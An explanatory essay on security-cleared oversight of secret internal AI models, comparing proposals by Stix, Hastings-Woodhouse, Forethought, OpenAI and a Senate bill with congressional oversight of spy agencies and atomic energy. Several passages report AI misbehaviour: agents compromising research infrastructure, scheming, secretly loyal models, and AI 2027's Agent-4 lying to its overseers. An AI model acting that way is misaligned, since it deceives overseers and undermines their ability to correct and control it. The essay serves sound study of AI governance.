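# Security-Cleared Oversight of Secret AI Development

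## Secret AI models and how spy agencies are overseen

Security-cleared oversight of AI development is a proposed way to check work that an AI company keeps secret. A small group of outsiders (legislators, officials, judges or technical experts) would see confidential information about the company's models and have to keep it confidential. Such a group is a cleared oversight body, and the company, agency or program it checks is the overseen organization. The best-known precedent is the two congressional committees that oversee United States spy agencies, so the case for the proposal depends partly on how those committees have worked.

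### Models without a public

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and keeps it in-house. A researcher wants the next model to be better at mathematics and describes a change to the training method. The March model writes the code, starts a small trial run, finds the bug that crashed it, runs the trial again and compares the scores. If the change helps, the researchers add it to the main training run for the next model. By autumn, the March model has written a good part of the code used to train its successor, and nobody outside the company has used the March model.

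Real companies already work somewhat like this. *Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The work also went wrong in ways that matter to outsiders. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

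There are commercial reasons to expect more secret models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest labor, so a model that can do their work helps the leading company pull further ahead, and that company may gain by showing its competitors less. Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if the developer alone can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also include models available to customers if the developer uses them internally for sensitive work such as research or making training data. The wider definition fits the oversight problem better, because releasing a model does not reveal how its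 developer uses it internally.

Many people examine a released model without being appointed to do so. Researchers test it, users complain about it, reporters write up the complaints and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a purely internal model produces none of these signals, so information about it leaves the company only when the company allows it. Keeping a model internal also removes the public pressure that often leads companies to fix problems.

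Testing a related public model is a poor substitute for testing the internal model itself. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or launch training runs. A public chatbot has no such permissions, so good test results for it are weak evidence of how a version with them would behave.

Developers sometimes let outsiders test their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but such access depends on the developer's consent. Legal duties are more limited. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to send the state quarterly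 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for independently verifying them.

OpenAI favors a requirement to report publicly on progress toward AI that improves itself, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. But developers have fair reasons to hide some of the detail an inspector would want. Competitors could learn from figures on how a company divides its computing power that a new training run has begun, and hurry their own. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. Proposals for cleared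 oversight bodies rely on the same arrangement, which Congress has been trying to make work with the spy agencies for decades.

### How Congress came to oversee the spies

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947 and two years later exempted it from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations. In the Senate, oversight fell to two subcommittees with no real authority over the agency. They met rarely, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought the CIA needed secrecy to be effective but that unquestioned secrecy would invite abuse. He first proposed a joint committee to oversee the agency in 1953, but the Senate voted the idea down in 1956, 27 to 59.

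Before 1975, the CIA was already under a kind of secret oversight by a few senior men whom it trusted and who mostly preferred not to ask questions. Their oversight did not expose the agency's domestic spying. It came to light in December 1974, when the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote in the *New York Times* that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter.

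A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, creating what became known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church of Idaho. With a staff that reached 150, the committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. The figures come from the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee uncovered SHAMROCK and MINARET, two programs through which the National Security Agency monitored wire communications to and from the United States. It also documented COINTELPRO, the FBI's long campaign to disrupt and discredit groups and people it considered a threat, including Martin Luther King Jr. In its final report, in April 1976, the committee blamed the abuses mainly on a failure to apply the Constitution's checks and balances and made 96 recommendations.

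The Church Committee held most of its hearings behind closed doors to protect "sources and methods", meaning the informants and techniques that may stop working, or get someone killed, if an adversary learns of them. That remains the standard reason for confidential oversight. But a press report prompted the committee's investigation, and after months of closed work it held televised hearings and published its findings, so it doesn't show that confidential oversight works by itself. Reporters have much less to start from when an AI model has no outside users.

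The Senate made intelligence oversight permanent on May 19, 1976, by creating the Select Committee on Intelligence, and the House followed in 1977 with its own Permanent Select Committee. Some of the founders worried from the beginning that the agencies could capture their overseers. Senator Abe Ribicoff defended an eight-year limit on membership by warning that senators who stayed longer might become "apologists for the intelligence apparatus". The founding resolution, as amended and printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, no longer contains the limit.

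### The duty to inform

A committee cannot ask about a program it has never heard of. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem in AI regulation, where overseers need information that only oversight could compel. For intelligence agencies, the United States addresses this problem with a duty to inform, which legally requires them to tell their overseers what they are doing without being asked.

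The Senate's 1976 resolution stated this duty only as "the sense of the Senate", which is not binding. Congress put a duty into statute in 1980 and rewrote it in 1991. Under section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also ensure that the committees are told promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and what the government is doing to correct it. Section 3092 requires agency heads to report significant intelligence failures and provide material that either committee requests.

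Agency heads must report only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which an agency could read as permission to withhold information. But under section 3091, nothing in the chapter authorizes withholding information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may tell only eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight.

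All these duties fall on the government. If a private company does intelligence work on an agency's behalf, the agency must report it. A company training a model for its own purposes has no duty to the intelligence committees under these sections.

### Clearances and trade secrets

A security clearance is a federal agency's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified national security information. Members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, and other federal judges appointed by the President do not need one because their office makes them eligible. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that members of Congress are exempt because the Constitution sets the qualifications for their seats and no agency may add to them. All these officials still need a reason to see a particular secret (a "need to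 know"), and in practice agencies show members of Congress what their committee work requires.

Congressional staff must have clearances, and those are scarce. Each House member may have two cleared aides in their personal office, and neither may have access to the category of information that covers intelligence sources and methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees. The watchdog group POGO, in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, argues that this weakens oversight because members rely on aides to sift material that the aides often cannot see. The problem would probably be worse with AI, because a legislator reading a technical evaluation alone may not know what to ask.

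Outside experts face a different obstacle because they can't apply for a clearance independently. A federal agency has to sponsor them, and in fiscal year 2019 the fastest 90 percent of top secret cases took 172 days on average. Whoever grants the clearance also influences who does the overseeing. In 2006 Representative Steve Buyer proposed requiring House members on the intelligence committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee to obtain clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that the executive branch would then approve the members of the committees that oversee it. The same objection applies to a panel of AI experts if the agency vetting them has its own interest in the models.

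A more basic problem for AI is that a company's unreleased model does not become classified information just because it is secret or even dangerous. The Senate's security manual defines classified information as "official information" that needs protection, under a statute or executive order, in the interests of national security. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), training code and internal test results are private property rather than official information, and the law protects them, if at all, as trade secrets. The government can classify what its own agencies learn about a model, but that does not make the model itself classified.

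A security clearance therefore gives no right of access to an AI company's secrets, and neither does a senator's right to see classified information by virtue of office. Someone who leaked what the company had shown them would also not face punishment under the classification rules. A cleared AI oversight body would need one legal basis for access and another for secrecy. A statute could provide both. A contract with a nondisclosure agreement could too, but only for as long as the company was willing to sign.

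### Seeing, demanding, publishing, stopping

People often use "access" and "oversight" without distinguishing between four things a body may have separately: the ability to see information, the right to demand it, the right to publish it, and the power to stop the activity. The Senate intelligence committee has some of each of the first three but very little power to stop an activity.

The organization being overseen has a duty to inform the committee, but the committee learns only as much as the organization candidly reports. The committee's right to demand information is stronger. It can subpoena witnesses and documents to check what officials have told it, provided it has some idea where to look.

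The committee can publish secret information, but the process is slow. Any member can force a vote on releasing information, which the committee must hold within five days, but the Senate resolution does not allow a senator to publish it alone. If the majority votes to publish something that the executive branch wants kept secret, the President has five days to object personally and in writing. The matter may then go to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can approve the release, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes a similar procedure under House rules.

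Section 3091 states that agencies do not need the committees' approval before they begin an activity. The committee therefore has neither prior approval, a rule that nothing may start until the overseer authorizes it, nor halt power, the legal authority to order a suspension. It does have some control over funding, because the 1976 resolution requires the Senate to pass an authorization before it appropriates funds for the main intelligence agencies. This gives the committee real leverage over a program that runs for years, but little over one that will be finished by the next budget. The leverage also doesn't extend to a private developer's research, because Congress does not fund it.

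These differences determine what overseers can do when they find a problem. Someone who sees a worrying test result under a nondisclosure agreement, and has no other power, can only object to the company in private. With a right to publish, the same person could involve the press, the courts and voters.

Secret oversight also provides legitimation, even without any of the stronger powers. Legitimation is the acceptance an activity gains because people know an overseer has seen it, whether or not the overseer could have changed it. Some early supporters of intelligence oversight wanted this effect. In 1955 the Hoover Commission, a study of government operations ordered by Congress, recommended a permanent watchdog group partly to "enhance public confidence" in intelligence work. There is nothing wrong with that aim if the confidence is deserved.

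By December 2012, when the Senate was debating the renewal of a surveillance law, the overseers were offering their own knowledge as a reason for the public to have less. The intelligence committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, explained why further disclosure was unnecessary with the words "We are the public". Its vice chair, Saxby Chambliss, opposed a proposed report on how the surveillance affected privacy, on the ground that the committees were already doing their job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability*, which recorded both remarks, noted that the committee had held one public hearing that year, the fewest in at least 25 years. (A congressional official replied that there had been no nominees who needed hearings.)

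Neither remark shows that the committee was failing in private, since it may have been forcing changes that outsiders could not see. Outsiders face the same difficulty with every arrangement of this kind, and for years they can be unable to tell whether a cleared body for AI is changing what developers do with their secret models or mainly making it acceptable. It is evidence of a working check if officials alter or drop a program after a closed briefing, and of legitimation if the program continues unchanged while its defenders point out that the overseers knew.

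## Proposals for confidential oversight of internal AI models

Since early 2025, researchers, two US senators and one AI developer have published plans for showing outsiders what a company's unreleased models can do. Some would give a board the final say on whether the company may use a model at all, while others would only let a government tester recommend changes. The plans also differ on who the outsiders are, what they see and how early they see it.

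### Approval before internal use

Stix and colleagues propose a plan that a company could adopt by itself. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The plan divides oversight between two bodies. An internal deployment team of company staff tests each new model and enforces limits on its use. A separate overseeing board decides whether the company may use the model internally. The company could appoint independent experts to this board. Once models become a national security concern, officials from selected government agencies could sit on it instead.

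Suppose a company has trained a model and wants it to write research code. The team first tests the model with help from outside experts who sign nondisclosure agreements. It looks in particular for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. If the results cross a threshold the company set in advance, the team adds the safeguards the company promised for that case. It then sends the board a report on the tests and a "system card" describing what the model can do. The board can ask for more tests. The team turns on access only after the board is satisfied and has written rules on who may use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full use and sales staff none. The board could then review internal use daily and recheck permissions after a near miss.

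This is a power of prior approval, which Congress never gave its intelligence committees. Stix and colleagues defend it by pointing to other dangerous technologies that governments control long before anyone sells them. A manufacturer cannot test-fly a new kind of aircraft without an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which also restricts where the aircraft may fly. A test reactor needs a construction permit and an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even if it will never sell electricity. These comparisons are imperfect because a crash or a reactor accident usually does local damage, so Stix and colleagues give more weight to the rules for pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where harm can spread widely and is hard to reverse.

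Even if private experts filled the board, the government would receive confidential material, including the system card, the rules on internal use, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards adopted in response. In some cases the company would add a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The public would get only an outline. Officials could use the full material to prepare an emergency plan with the company, and they could veto certain decisions where the stakes were high.

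The plan's weakness is that it relies on companies to constrain themselves. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board's strength depends on its authority and its protection from people who could disband or overrule it, and they cite OpenAI's experience. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. That board could not make the dismissal last, even though it had the legal power to fire him. A board set up by the company itself, with authority only over internal deployment, would have less power.

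### A board that Congress empowers

A statute would give a board a stronger legal basis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to limit the risks if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas) and ran it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. Under the proposal, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over the project's riskiest steps. The board would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centers, information and staff.

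Technical teams would report to the project's leadership, including the board, regularly, such as every quarter. They would also report each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a worrying ability from an agreed list. The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before internal deployment, and before the project gave a model access to more systems, data or computing power. For each vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, and the project could go ahead only if a supermajority agreed.

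Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board's design mostly on nuclear history. In 1945 the Manhattan Project had a civilian Interim Committee to advise the President. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not members and their recommendations did not bind it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members, whom the Senate confirms. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The proposed AI board's decisions would be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

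Finding the experts would be harder than it is for nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and suggests looking for members in government testing bodies and small independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

Nobody yet knows how to build a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a board that applied the standard strictly would have to stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely. It is less clear that a government would accept pauses. A President who had centralized AI development to beat China would also choose the board members who could halt it, and would have a strong reason to prefer people who would accept weaker evidence of safety.

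### Legislators, allies and the risk of a small circle

Both of these boards concentrate knowledge in a few hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, treats that concentration as a danger in itself. It argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power even in an established democracy, because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Company executives or government leaders could keep the strongest models to themselves. They could also train models with secret loyalties, so that a system that appeared to serve the public would actually serve one person.

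Forethought therefore proposes telling many more people about internal models. Information too dangerous to publish would still go to a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, expert bodies such as AI safety institutes, and several legislators from each major party. They would learn what the models can do, who is using them, for what, and with how much computing power. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and that any redactions were justified. Ideally, the auditors would see the training data, the training code and its change history so that they could look for secret loyalties.

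Some of these outsiders would also be able to use the models themselves, which a briefing would not allow. For example, a legislator's staff could ask a powerful model to look for gaps in the company's account, although a model with a secret loyalty would be poorly suited to this.

Forethought wants contracts that let both the government and the developer veto especially dangerous projects, which it regards as a relatively practical first step. Regulation could add a requirement for prior approval. If the government ran a single national project, legislative committees and courts should oversee it, and ideally allied countries too. Involving so many overseers increases the chance of leaks, so Forethought would restrict the most dangerous military capabilities more tightly while keeping several government bodies involved.

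The government can also need oversight. A 2026 executive order gives parts of it access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that such access needs its own oversight.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a small committee through this kind of crisis. A company called OpenBrain uses a secret model, Agent-4, for most of its research. Its safety staff find signs that the model is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. This is a clear case of legitimation, because the White House tells the public that much-needed oversight is in place before the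 committee has decided anything. As with the CIA in 1974, the overseers were brought in only after a leak.

After the committee hears both sides, the story splits into two versions. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. Although a story can't show how a real committee would vote, this one illustrates how much would depend on one or two people when the evidence is ambiguous and some of the voters run the company under review.

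In the happier version, the committee grows to include the President and the heads of rival companies, and it controls what the most powerful AI in the country is trained to value. Members can all read the logs of each other's conversations with the models, so nobody can plot in secret. But this only protects the members from each other. They wonder whether anyone should guard against the committee itself, and mostly put the question off. When an election comes, they give both parties equal access to the AI, partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo has since discussed a different approach, in which the United States and China would be far more open about their AI research.

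### Government testers

Other plans would have a government agency do the testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to set up a testing program for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and supply material on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The program would have to start within 90 days of enactment, and developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

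A right to demand the weights themselves goes well beyond what a company-appointed board would have. The bill is less definite about what happens next, but it would have the department send Congress a detailed recommendation each year on how the federal government should oversee advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill does not authorize the department to regulate developers and provides no new funding, but argues that a duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, amounts to regulation in practice. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it had not become law by February 2026.

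OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under agreements with developers. CAISI would have access to classified computing systems and to other agencies' expertise on cyberattacks and weapons. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

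A model that a company uses only internally would not trigger this evaluation. For these models, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside organizations that CAISI has certified. The assessments would cover "highly capable internal deployments", security, internal monitoring and progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. The assessors would report their findings to CAISI, which would inform policymakers and national security agencies. Because the assessments would be periodic, the government might learn about a secret model only after the company had been using it for months.

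OpenAI's plan would also require developers to report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models". If that phrase covers only released models and not those in internal use, developers might not have to report an incident like the one in July 2026, when agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reviews the plan line by line in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan argues that an evaluation the government cannot enforce is "mandatory" mainly in name. Developers would still have to publish the findings and their response, and could still face liability for severe harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this problem worse because the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan proposes matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it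 a limited extension when it runs late.

Khan finds two gaps in how confidential information would be handled. First, OpenAI's proposal would let developers redact their public reports to protect security and trade secrets, categories broad enough to hide almost anything. Khan proposes that developers also file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, so that someone outside the company can see what is missing. Second, within the government, CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and agencies would need a way to share it with them. Khan says neither arrangement exists in usable form. Even if both did, the clearances would not give staff access to developers' own secrets.

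Khan also questions the use of private assessors. There are only about five leading developers, so government employees could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and more independently than firms that the developers pay. But the government would still depend on the industry for knowledge. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of self-improvement together with developers, and whoever defines those measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan warns that if industry has too much influence over them, CAISI would lend a government's credibility to the companies' preferences.

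OpenAI refused to let the evaluator block a release, but Khan notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests.

### What the plans take from intelligence oversight

| Plan | Who looks | What they see, and when | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Outside experts or government officials | Test reports and system cards, before internal use | Approve, restrict or refuse internal use |
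| Hastings-Woodhouse | Civilian experts with authority from Congress | Safety cases and on-site access, from before training | Refuse each major step |
| Forethought | Employees, officials, auditors and legislators | Capabilities, uses and safeguards, as development proceeds | Veto some projects, through contracts or regulation |
| *AI 2027* | Company leaders and government officials | Staff briefings after a leak; later, all internal logs | Continue, slow or redirect the work |
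| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Code, weights and training data, on request | Test models and advise Congress, with fines for noncompliance |
| OpenAI | CAISI and certified assessors | Models before release; internal use periodically | Recommend safeguards |

None of these plans is modeled mainly on the congressional intelligence committees. Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly copies an intelligence communications system called CRITIC, which was established in 1959 to carry urgent warnings from US agencies to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. An AI project could use a similar channel to report a dangerous capability to top officials quickly, but this would not help Congress check what those officials did with the warning.

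Forethought's plan is the closest to intelligence oversight, since it would share secrets with legislators from all major parties and have committees and courts oversee a national project. It recommends these institutions without specifying details such as a committee's membership or rules. The boards in the other plans resemble the intelligence committees mainly in keeping what they learn confidential. Stix and colleagues borrow from the regulation of dangerous products, Hastings-Woodhouse from nuclear safety, and OpenAI from state AI laws and CAISI's existing testing.

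A congressional committee devoted to AI, with its own cleared staff and a requirement that private developers keep it informed, would more closely resemble the intelligence committees. None of the six plans describes such a committee in detail. The intelligence committees oversee the executive branch, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and OpenAI's plan would have the executive branch inspect companies and report its findings to Congress. Legislators would therefore rely on both the developer and the inspecting agency to be candid.

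## Congress and secret weapons programs

Congress gave one small committee on nuclear energy an expert staff, a right to information and control over legislation. It settled for annual reports on the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs, and some parts of those reports are open to only a few members. Both cases resemble secret AI development more closely than spying does, because the overseers had to judge an unfinished technology largely from what its builders told them.

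### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, almost nobody in Congress knew about the atomic bomb project. The government hid the project's funding in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved the money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. It put the nuclear program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five of each from the same party. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had argued for keeping an earlier panel small because the military would more readily trust a few members with secrets.

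The act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. The committee could also check what the commission told it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee averaged about 20 staff, at a time when most standing committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. It could hire technical experts, set their pay, and borrow people and facilities from the agencies it oversaw.

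The joint committee also had unusual power over legislation. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which usually sent identical reports to the House and Senate. If the two chambers still passed different versions, members of the joint committee negotiated the final text. Starting in 1951, Congress also required the commission to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them. For example, the commission had to wait 30 days before exchanging restricted nuclear data with another country, which gave Congress time to block the exchange. This "legislative veto" came close to a power to halt the decisions it covered, and the committee often got its way without using it. An AI committee couldn't have the same power today, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive actions by a resolution that never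 goes to the President.

The committee's right to information took years to become effective. Senator Brien McMahon had led the effort to pass the 1946 act and had just become the committee's chairman when he said in a 1949 speech that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how quickly it was making more (quoted in Aftergood, 2013, *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*). In 1954, Congress extended the duty to inform the committee to cover the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested.

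By the 1970s, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had information that other senior legislators could not get. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but the military still refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas. After he joined the joint committee in 1971, he learned where they were, how many the country had and how the Pentagon bought them.

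The committee could also put pressure on officials who withheld information. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some because, he said, he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the commission. The intelligence committees' founding rules contain the same words, so the wording alone cannot explain how much the joint committee learned. The joint committee also had a large staff that knew what to ask for, and the commission needed its goodwill for laws, money and appointments.

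### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials then had to decide whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon they called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission asked its outside advisers, and their review is an early example of experts confidentially assessing a dangerous technology before anyone had built it.

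The General Advisory Committee (1949) was a panel of scientists and engineers with access to nuclear secrets. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and its members included the Nobel physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counselor and the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence staff before writing their report.

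The proposed bomb would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The advisers thought it would almost certainly need tritium, a scarcer form that ignites more easily, to start the reaction. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the advisers gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, designers could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The advisers expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with damage over hundreds of square miles.

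None of the eight panel members would endorse a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it, saying it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Fermi and Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated. The panel did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material.

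The advisers also recommended declassifying enough about the Super for the government to make a public statement. They had no right to publish anything themselves. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the question could not be "finally resolved within the Commission". The decision belonged to President Truman. The advisers discussed the subject again in early December, and none of them wanted to change their position.

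The joint committee's leaders favored the hydrogen bomb, and McMahon urged Truman to build it. That fall he also had the committee's staff study the weapon and its implications for international control (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue. McMahon's pressure was only one of several influences, since the Joint Chiefs had also supported the program and few officials wanted to risk the Soviet Union building the bomb first. But the country's best-informed legislators had favored a program that its best-informed technical panel opposed, and the public had heard very little of the argument. The panel's report stayed secret until the 1970s.

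Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later reviewed the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the advisers' opposition to have been basically correct. Their forecasts look reasonable but imperfect. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the five years they had forecast. The Soviet Union tested one in November 1955, although the advisers had doubted that it would have the weapon within a decade. Both countries began high-priority programs around the start of 1950, so it seems unlikely that American restraint alone would have prevented a Soviet bomb. Nobody tried the mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

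In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing followed a November 1953 letter to the FBI from William Borden, who had been the joint committee's staff director during the hydrogen bomb debate. Borden wrote that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. An AI expert who reviews secret models under a government clearance could also lose it after giving unwelcome advice.

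### How an overseer becomes a promoter

Overseers are "captured" when they come to serve the field they are supposed to check. The joint committee often wanted more nuclear technology than the commission did, so it did not fit the usual picture of captured overseers as lazy or deferential.

Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal studied the committee's first 15 years in a 1961 book that the Congressional Research Service draws on heavily. They concluded that the committee's most distinctive feature was a "positive sense of mission". It was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a "willing but cautious" commission to expand its programs. In the mid-1950s the committee pushed for faster development of civilian nuclear power. From 1957 it used its control of legislation to start projects that the administration opposed, and it rejected budget limits that would have ruled out projects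 it wanted.

Symington, a member of the committee, was shocked by how closely it worked with the commission and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program. In 1960, Representative Craig Hosmer, another member, complained that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before they were final, which kept it well informed but also made it a partner in those decisions. Legislators who help shape a program in private have a personal reason to defend it when it goes wrong.

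The rest of Congress was in a poor position to object. Few members knew much about atomic energy, other committees could not see much of the secret material, and the joint committee tried to issue unanimous reports. The committee and the executive branch therefore settled many important questions in private. According to a 1974 White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress still felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters, even though the committee published many unclassified reports.

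The committee's record has a serious defense. Admirers credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with rescuing the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile Navy leaders, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would have invested substantially less and had less advanced technology. Promoting nuclear technology was arguably part of the committee's job. McMahon told the Senate when he explained the 1946 bill that Congress needed to assist the commission with new laws as well as assess its work. The committee also got perhaps more information from the executive branch than any committee since. In 2004, the commission investigating the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional and suggested the joint committee as a model for fixing it,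 but Congress did not take up the idea.

All of this is good evidence that the committee was powerful, but weaker evidence that it was a good overseer, since it helped to build most of the achievements listed. The clearest test came when the public began to worry about reactor safety and nuclear waste. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics saw as an obvious conflict of interest, and the committee had much the same conflict. By the early 1970s, some committee members had doubts about promoting nuclear power, and some wanted to turn the committee into a general energy committee.

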